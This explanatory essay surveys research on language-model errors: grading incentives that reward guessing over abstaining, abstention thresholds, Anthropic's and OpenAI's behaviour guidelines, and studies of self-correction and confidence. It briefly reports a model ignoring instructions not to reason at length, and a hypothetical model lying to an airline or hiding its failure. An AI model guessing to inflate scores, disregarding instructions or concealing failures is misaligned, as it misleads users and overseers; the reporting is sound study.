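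The full bound for birthdays subtracts some small corrections. If s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s at 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so the bound is about 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would do only slightly worse than this bound, so the bound is tight. They report that later experiments by other researchers have largely confirmed the relationship.

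The theorem is also consistent with how seldom models get the capitals of countries wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It does not explain why models are notorious for making up references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks are a poor way to store a catalog of titles. Mistakes in counting letters do not come from a missing fact either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

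On the fourth view, the result matters mainly because it shows how the errors could be removed. A model is strictly unable to know a birthday that was absent from its training text and its context, but it could avoid asserting a false one by abstaining more often than writers do in its training text. Pretraining works against that, but post-training need not, and Kalai and colleagues deny that such errors are an inherent defect of language models.

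### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues think false answers persist through post-training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A student graded this way should never leave an answer blank, and neither should a model.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1, and suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

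p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves

p > t

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is higher than the threshold, t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. With p = 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so a model should abstain. With p = 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. Under accuracy-only grading, the same two answers have expected scores of 0.6 and 0.9, and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

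This rule also changes which errors count as faults. When p is 0.9, one answer in ten will be wrong, but someone who holds the fourth view would not fault the model for it, because answering was still the best option. When p is 0.6, answering is a fault even in the six cases out of ten where the answer is right. The rule can guide a model only if the model has a usable estimate of p, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

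Kalai and colleagues give a real case in which the model that guessed worse had the higher accuracy. They asked two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table show the models' results, and the last two apply penalties to those results. Neither model had been warned of a penalty.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
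| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score if each error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if each error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Both models score below 0 in the last two rows, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher there.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives even a little credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses other language models to grade chat replies from 1 to 10. A reply that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while one with factual errors can count as "fair" and get 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than admitting uncertainty. They conclude that adding a few more tests for made-up answers would not help much, because developers would still choose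 between models by their scores on the main tests.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Their remedy is an "open rubric", in which the question includes the grading rule. For instance, an instruction might specify that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the instruction is to make its best guess. The same model can then take both kinds of test, just as students guess in some exams and leave blanks in others.

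Kalai and colleagues tested what difference this makes by adding a simple safeguard to four models and running them on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The software kept the first answer if they agreed and replaced it with "I don't know" if they didn't. The table gives average scores, and the last three columns deduct 1 point for each error.

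| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: without → with safeguard | Score, no rule stated, no safeguard | Score, rule stated, no safeguard | Score, rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would leave it out. When the rule was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. It did so even when the penalty was zero, because the software then used the comparison to pick the better of the two answers.

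The difference between the third and fourth columns matters more for judging models. With the same weights and questions, adding only an instruction raised every model's score. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. By the definition of unused ability, these models could have withheld some of their wrong answers. In all but one case, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

But the models did not abstain nearly enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below 0 without the safeguard, although the instructions included the penalty. Their ability to withhold doubtful answers was therefore limited. The safeguard helped by providing an external sign of doubt, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The same comparison would have revealed the disagreement among the three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai. However, it requires extra runs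 of the model and software to compare the answers, so whether it was an option depends on whether one is judging the model or the product.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Someone judging an ordinary reply therefore has to decide how much harm a wrong answer would do, which varies. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. They also grade replies only as right, wrong or abstaining, which leaves no category for a reply such as "I would guess…".

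The same calculation can include other options if someone decides how many points to deduct for using them. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. A search would raise this chance to 95%, but the delay would lose 0.1 points. Searching is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.7 points, compared with 0 for abstaining and −0.6 for answering at once. A model that could have searched would be at fault for abstaining, though less than for guessing.

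### Anthropic's constitution

Developers have started to include similar expectations in their descriptions of how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated", which includes admitting uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has.

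Anthropic also lists the limits of Claude's position. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, and it cannot always check claims, gather more information, take time to reflect or consult colleagues. Someone may be deceiving it. Its errors can repeat across many conversations, and a chain of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion.

Anthropic gives these limits as reasons for caution about drastic action, not as a general excuse for wrong answers. Its example is a Claude that finds evidence of a huge fraud while doing a task for a business. Anthropic says that someone in Claude's position should prefer to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue, rather than, say, alert the authorities. It does not say that Claude reasons worse than a person would. The limits rule out some options and make others better. The same reasoning extends easily to factual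 questions, where a model that cannot check a claim can still tell the user so.

Anthropic comes close to stating the fourth view outright in a passage about users who give false reasons for a request. It says that Claude behaves reasonably if it does its best on a sensible reading of the information it has, even if that information turns out to be false, and that the person who supplied it then bears part of the responsibility for any harm. Anthropic also suggests imagining the same message from 1,000 different users and choosing the best way to respond to all of them, since Claude's decisions are more like policies than single choices. Russell and Subramanian's standard likewise assesses a program over a whole environment. For questions of fact, one could imagine 1,000 questions, each with a 60% chance that the model knows the answer, and ask whether it should answer them all and be wrong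 about 400 times.

When Claude makes a mistake, Anthropic wants it to care about the consequences, take ownership, and try to learn and grow as an ethically mature adult would, without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". Anthropic thinks fear of failure distorts judgment, and hopes that a model without it will be readier to express uncertainty or push back. It is unclear how a model could learn from a mistake it will not remember. Magnus and colleagues, who think chatbots cannot genuinely apologize, would presumably also doubt that a chatbot can own a mistake. But much of what Anthropic asks for is visible in a reply. A model that has given a wrong date can say it was wrong, give the right date if it has one, and point out what else depended on the error.

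### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and list honesty and factuality among its subjects. Kalai and colleagues report that the December 2025 version ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A model could follow it with a confidence threshold for answering of either 1% or 99%.

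The early-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made expressing uncertainty a fairly weak default. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a guideline, along with asking clarifying questions when appropriate, and lists avoiding factual errors as a user-level rule. A user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, whereas context alone can outweigh a guideline, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The spec therefore held models more firmly to avoiding errors, which they cannot always do, than to expressing uncertainty, which they usually can.

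Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added a section on the model's capabilities and limits to its guidelines, in the version of 18 August 2026. On 29 October OpenAI reorganized the guidelines around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now be open about what they know and do not know.

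Two examples from the October version concern the options a model has. In one, a user who wants help comparing job offers has previously mentioned a preference for predictable hours. Infobae explains that the model may rely on this preference if it shows the user that assumption and lets them correct it. In the other, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. It may have had no honest way to get the fee waived, so it is not at fault for failing, but it would be at fault if it lied to the airline or hid the failure.

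The two companies differ more in approach than in what they want a model to do when it does not know something. Thezvi describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character, and thinks the October revision widened this gap. Rules are easier to check in a single reply, but a description of character may help more in situations nobody foresaw. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully live up to these descriptions.

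### A habit that came from training

A defender of the model can object that training produced its habit of guessing. The weights and the context together fix the probability of every possible reply. If accuracy-only grading has trained the weights to make a guess nearly certain, then abstaining was never a real option, and the fourth view becomes the same as the first.

The origin of a habit does not determine how hard it is to change. Kalai and colleagues added their instruction to the prompt after Grok 4's training was over, and the model still gave better-judged replies. If training had removed the option of abstaining, the instruction could not have restored it.

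The objector can answer that this sentence changed the context. The person who asked about PGGB had not mentioned penalties, and in that context the model's probabilities were fixed. A defender of the fourth view therefore has to appeal to unused ability, which includes what the model would have done with a different prompt. People often use "could have" this way about each other. "She could have answered in French" can be true of someone who would have done so if asked. But not every change to the prompt is a fair test. Almost any model will write "I don't know" when told to write exactly that, whether or not it can tell when to abstain. Stating a grading rule is a better test, because the model still has to work out which questions to skip.

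The objection works better against blame. The model did not choose how developers graded it, just as it did not choose its training data, so it has the same excuse. The people who picked the tests have less of an excuse, especially now that the problem is well known. Kalai and colleagues similarly treat this as a problem of incentives that developers can change.

How much grading contributes to the habit is less certain than their account suggests, because they did not train models under different grading schemes and compare the results. Their experiment shows that a stated penalty would make a safeguard look good on a test, and they infer that developers would then adopt it. GPT-5-mini also declined 63% of SimpleQA questions although most prominent tests give no credit for declining, so OpenAI must have had other reasons to train it to abstain.

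### A model that always abstains

Answering nothing is a poor way for a model judged by its options to escape criticism. Nobody would want to use a model that never answered, and Anthropic's constitution says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. The constitution also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty.

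The threshold rule does not reward constant abstention either, if the model can tell its good answers from its doubtful ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of 100 questions and a 60% chance on the other 60. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, answering only the 40 earns 40 × 0.6 = 24 points on average. Answering all 100 earns 24 − 60 × 0.6 = −12, and answering none earns 0, so a model that never answers passes up an option worth 24 points. Under accuracy-only grading, answering everything would earn 72 points and answering only the 40 would earn 36.

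The objection has more force against actual models, because the four frontier models would have scored higher on SimpleQA by staying silent when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. If errors are that harmful, silence on such questions is the right policy until the models get better at telling which answers to withhold. SimpleQA's questions are hard, however, so this does not mean that the same models should decline easy questions, such as what the capital of France is.

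Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers a model gives. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of the questions, down from 63.2%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it had been withholding roughly one right answer for every ten wrong ones, and abstaining was worthwhile at any threshold above about 9%. The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, so it too had been withholding some right answers. A user who can check an answer in a few seconds might prefer to see those guesses, as long as the model labels them as guesses.

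## Can models correct their errors within a conversation?

When ChatGPT denied that María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Prize, the user had already put the right answer in its context. Most experiments on self-correction give the model less help. Researchers ask it to check its work without telling it whether there is an error, then count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

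### The early evidence against self-correction

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models gave better answers after criticizing their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these groups had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. The models therefore never revised a correct answer, so revision could not lower their scores.

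Under that rule, guessing does nearly as well as self-criticism. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-3.5 got 75.8% right. Suppose it had replaced each wrong choice with a random pick from the other four options and, if that was wrong too, with a random pick from the remaining three. Its score would have risen to

75.8 + 24.2 × ¼ + 24.2 × ¾ × ⅓ ≈ 87.9%

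With up to two rounds of self-criticism and the answer key, it reached 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues then ran the test without the answer key. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
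| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2, school math | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

On the math problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review instruction on GPT-4-Turbo, and none improved its score. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

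Research on "snowballing" suggested that models sometimes failed to use knowledge they had. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

Later work measured how strongly one error leads to another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) divides the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim by the chance of one after a supported claim. This ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. Difficult topics explain part of this, since a model that knows little about a subject will make many unsupported claims in a row. Among replies that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio was lower but still rose with model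 size, from 1.08 to 1.71.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models got hard science questions wrong, they repeated a mistake already in the conversation over 75% of the time. Some repetition is inevitable because each question has only three wrong options. But the researchers had picked the earlier mistakes at random, so the models were not simply returning to errors they already favored.

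### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed an experiment to distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge to correct an error from one that has the knowledge but does not use it. It has four steps:

1. Take a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and "The answer is 3."
2. Put the wrong answer where the model's own reply goes, and let the model continue as if it had written those words.
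3. In a separate trial, put the same words in the user's message instead.
4. Compare how often the model ends up with the right answer.

In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's "3" but leaves its own standing. Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

On simple questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was its own. Its blind spot was therefore about 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997).

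Tsui also used school math problems with a planted error, and harder problems with errors that other models had made. Across all three sets, 14 open models that do not write long reasoning before they answer had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. Tsui could test few commercial models, because most companies do not let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply.

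Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On the school math problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% the models achieved when the user made the error. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui blames the training data. The examples that teach models how to reply are mostly polished answers, and in the collections Tsui examined for ordinary models, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Two other collections were written by reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. The typical example contained 30 such words in one of these collections and 170 in the other.

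As two small models processed the error, another experiment shifted the numbers inside them toward the pattern that a user's message produces. The text stayed the same, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school math problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. This supports Tsui's view that the models treat the same words differently depending on whose turn they appear in. "Wait" hardly shifted these numbers toward that pattern, so it seems to work in some other way.

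### What the blind spot rate leaves out

Because the blind spot is a ratio, a model can have a small one and still correct few errors. After extra training, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 21% on the harder problems, but it recovered from only 23.2% of its own errors and 29.5% of the user's.

The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Suppose a share e of a model's answers are wrong, and a check fixes a share f of those but spoils a share s of the right answers. The check raises accuracy only if

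e × f > (1 − e) × s

In a test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 got 4.5% of the school math problems wrong. If it had reviewed its answers and fixed 80% of those errors, its score would still have fallen if it had also made more than 3.8% of its right answers wrong. A model can therefore be good at fixing planted errors and still do worse when it reviews all its work.

Another limitation is that the models did not make the planted errors themselves. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the kind of question. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, although a few corrections may have been lucky second tries. The models may have been unable to correct the rest,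 or may have needed a better prompt. The 64.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the blind spot exists, but not an estimate of how many everyday errors a model could have corrected.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from how a disturbance spreads through a model's internal numbers. They describe the spread with a matrix and use its spectral radius, ρ, to measure whether a disturbance fades (ρ below 1) or persists (ρ of 1 or more). According to their first theorem, a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. According to their second, a word such as "Wait" releases the correction exactly when its strength, κ, satisfies

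κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu's two theorems do not fit together. To explain Tsui's result, they set ρ at 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, and estimate the strength of "Wait" at 0.243. But under their first theorem, there is no blind spot when ρ is 0.95. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it "vacuous". In proving the second theorem, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold but then conclude that it must be above it.

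Their account of the experiment is also wrong. They treat a user's error as text and the model's own error as an internal disturbance, but Tsui planted both as text. Their results are hard to reconcile, since they report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models whose individual rates average about 36%. Tsui's explanation, which attributes the blind spot to training data, has much better support.

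### Checking in a fresh session

If models overlook errors in their own turn, moving the text to a new conversation might help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. The last column of the table combines the previous two into one score.

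| Review | Planted errors found | Complaints that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Song first reported that reviewing in a new session beat all the alternatives. In a revised version, Song withdrew most of that claim because the advantage over a single review in the same session came from one of three runs. Song also excluded a run whose records could not be verified. Song still reports that a second review works better in a new session than in the old one, but the difference may be partly due to language, because the model reviewed in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the old ones.

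Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so the old conversation was not the main obstacle. When a new session does catch an error, this shows that the model's weights contained what the correction required. But the model still has not corrected the error within the original context, and only the user could open the new session.

### Models that reason before they answer

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Much of their advantage over ordinary models seems to come from interrupting themselves. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, recovered from 56.7% of the errors planted in its own output, and from 90.2% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, recovered from 90.8% without the added word.

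Reasoning also helps keep mistakes from accumulating. In the long tasks described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and larger models were no more resistant. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

Most useful correction happens before a model settles on its first answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on math problems and found that usually fewer than 2% of their later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five answers when it checked them afterward, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and made three right answers wrong. *FoE* (2026) reports that 67.1% of corrections within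 a model's first solution were real. In later solutions, most attempted corrections either changed the wording and kept the faulty logic or corrected nothing.

These models can also recheck the wrong thing. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning. Large models identified such thoughts almost perfectly when asked about them, but often failed to recover when the thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures, the model had at least one "aha moment" in which it reconsidered a detail without noticing that it was solving the wrong problem.

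The benefit also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper describes as mostly pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall (58.4% to 54.1%).

A stronger model may correct a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposed that the stronger model's errors are "deeper". A selection effect could produce the same result, since a model that avoids all the easy errors has only hard ones left to correct.

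A convincing explanation of a mistake is not good evidence that a model can avoid it next time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found that a model's account of its own error could fail to match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

### Training a model to correct itself

Companies can train models to correct themselves more often. Tsui gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on 5,306 written examples of reasoning with errors and corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about math, but the model improved on math problems, so it probably learned when to correct itself rather than any new mathematics. The percentage slightly overstates the improvement, because on two of the three test sets the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which shrinks the ratio. But on the school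 math problems, the rate at which it recovered from its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into correct reasoning and trained models to notice and fix them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and sometimes a model caught its error and then repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the artificial errors and the ones models actually make.

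The two results are compatible, because Tsui tested the retrained model on planted errors, while Wu and colleagues found that models had difficulty with their own. They think this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training rewards the attempts that end well, so the model practices on its own errors instead of someone else's.

Such training may strengthen an existing ability. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the working of open models, including some with no special training in long reasoning. The models often corrected the errors within the same reply. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding, but the position of the error may matter. Tsui's planted text typically ended with a wrong answer, whereas a model still partway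 through its working has more opportunity to correct the error.

### How much a model can compute before the next word

A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation. Suppose it has 60 layers, and each layer can do at most one step of a task in which every step needs the result of the one before. The model can then complete at most 60 steps before it produces the next token. If it first writes out n tokens of working, each token becomes input for another pass through all the layers, and the limit rises to about 60 × n steps.

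Many tasks have shortcuts that make this limit less severe. For example, a program can track 1,000 swaps of objects between people in ten rounds by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A model that fails such a task in one pass may not have learned the shortcut. But if a task has no shortcut and needs more steps than the model's layers can perform, the model cannot solve it when it must answer immediately, though it could if it were allowed to write out the steps first.

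Current models often write out their reasoning without permission. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without written reasoning, reports difficulty stopping some of them from reasoning at length. Claude Opus 4.7 disregarded the instruction not to reason at length so often on some tests that the researchers had to force its replies into a fixed format.

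Writing out its reasoning helps a model more if it can find its mistakes. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which reflection helps when a model has a reasonable chance of locating an early error. In short arithmetic problems with one planted error, Qwen3-4B often identified the first wrong step, though it sometimes pointed to a later one. Other text in the context can weaken this checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reasoned and checked their work less when a problem came with a long input. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered some of the lost accuracy.

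A model cannot answer some questions correctly, however much it writes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use this to show that any language model that must answer either "stops" or "does not stop" will be wrong about infinitely many programs. A model that could also say "I don't know" would not have to be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that infinitely many failures can still be rare in practice.

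### Sorting the six sources of error

Each of the six sources of error makes some responses impossible but leaves others possible, so none is purely a matter of strict inability or of unused ability.

| Source of error | Strict inability | Often an unused ability |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Stating the fact reliably without a search | Declining to answer |
| Tokens that hide letters | Reading the letters directly from the token | Spelling the word out and counting |
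| Limited computation per token | Completing a long enough chain of steps at once | Writing out the working |
| Words already emitted | Deleting them | Adding a correction |
| Habits from training | None, if a fair prompt can overcome the habit | Hedging, checking or conceding |
| Corrections lost between conversations | Remembering the correction without a memory feature | Keeping to the correction for the rest of the conversation |

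The word "often" appears in the right-hand column because abilities vary between models. A small model may miscount letters even after spelling out the word, and a model that could add a correction may never do so if it can't tell that anything is wrong. The rows on emitted words and habits don't settle whether GPT-5.1 could have retracted "That didn't happen", the opening of its Maduro denial.

### Which sense of "can" the excuse needs

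Suppose a model leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own reply but fixes it as soon as someone adds "Wait". By the definition of unused ability, the model could have corrected the error, so "ought implies can" does not excuse it. A defender of the model may object, as with Grok 4 and the grading rule, that the added word changed the context.

That strict sense of "can" excuses too much. Tsui had the models always pick the most probable token, so almost no reply could have been different with the context unchanged. A careless slip would then be excused as fully as an error about an event that happened after the training data ended.

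A very loose sense of "can", in which a model can write any text with a nonzero probability, is no better. A model might by luck write "Wait" unprompted, but it might also write a perfect account of a raid it has no information about.

On a common account of human ability, which lies between these two, people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. For a model, "Wait" is roughly equivalent to trying, because it starts a second look. The familiar objection to this account is that a man terrified of spiders would succeed in picking one up if he tried, but his fear prevents him from trying, so it seems wrong to say that he can. A model that never starts a second look on its own may be in a similar position. If so, it has some excuse when nobody asks it to check, but a much weaker one when a simple request from the user would start the check.

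How much the added word helps also matters. "Wait" does not contain the right answer or the location of the error, but in a test where it always follows an error, it may hint that something is wrong. A fairer test would add "Wait" after right and wrong answers alike. If a model fixed most of the wrong answers and kept nearly all of the right ones, it would clearly be able to correct errors on its own. If it changed both about equally often, it would be able to revise an answer but not to tell when it should. The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 were closer to the second case.

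Unlike adding a word, retraining a model produces a different model, and changing its internal numbers, as Tsui did, interferes with the existing one. These changes suggest that the original model had the necessary knowledge, but they do not prove that it could have used it. They do show what its developer could have done.

Adding "Wait" matters less for reasoning models, because they often write it themselves. After a planted error in a school math problem, QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" 72.5% of the time. When such a model has checked its work and is still wrong, the error is more likely to be one it could not correct. The remaining errors of a model that checks itself well may therefore be more excusable than those of a model that never checks.

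## Can a model tell that it is about to be wrong?

Abstaining is a real option for a model only if something in it distinguishes the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. Suppose a model would answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If it declines 30 of them at random, it withholds about 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its remaining answers are no more reliable than before. If it could detect its errors perfectly in advance, it could decline exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong. The better a model can tell that it is about to be wrong, the stronger the case for faulting it when it answers anyway.

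### Three ways to measure confidence

The most direct measure is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. On a question with four numbered options, researchers can read off the probability of the number that the model picks. This is usually too high, so they often divide every option's score by a constant before turning the scores into probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 separate questions to find the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy, which for GPT-4o was 4.1. If the chosen option scores 8 and the other three score 4 each, the correction lowers its probability from

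1/(1 + 3e⁻⁴) ≈ 95%

to

1/(1 + 3e^(−4/4.1)) ≈ 47%

Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model a question with the answer it had just given, and had it rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

With open models, researchers can record the numbers that the model computes just before it answers. They then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer will be right.

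Researchers often compare such measures by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed, answer probabilities scored between 0.631 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.746 (GPT-4o), and self-ratings only between 0.533 and 0.604. A probe of Gemma's internal activity reached 0.59 at best, so it found no hidden knowledge of which answers were right. The paper's main text gives 0.90 for GPT-4o's answer probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.746 in its supplement.

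A model can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning of its errors. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects what models do. They turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions and ran four phases:

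1. The models answered with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded their confidence.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, which was to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activity to make it more or less confident on 500 of the questions.
4. The prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

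In the second phase, low confidence predicted abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia articles. Kumaran and colleagues then worked out each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstained half the time. For Gemma, their fitted curve reaches that point when

2.692 − 5.575 × confidence − 0.837 × ease = 0

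A question's "ease" is the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o got it right. At the average ease of 0.646, Gemma's implicit threshold is 38.6%.

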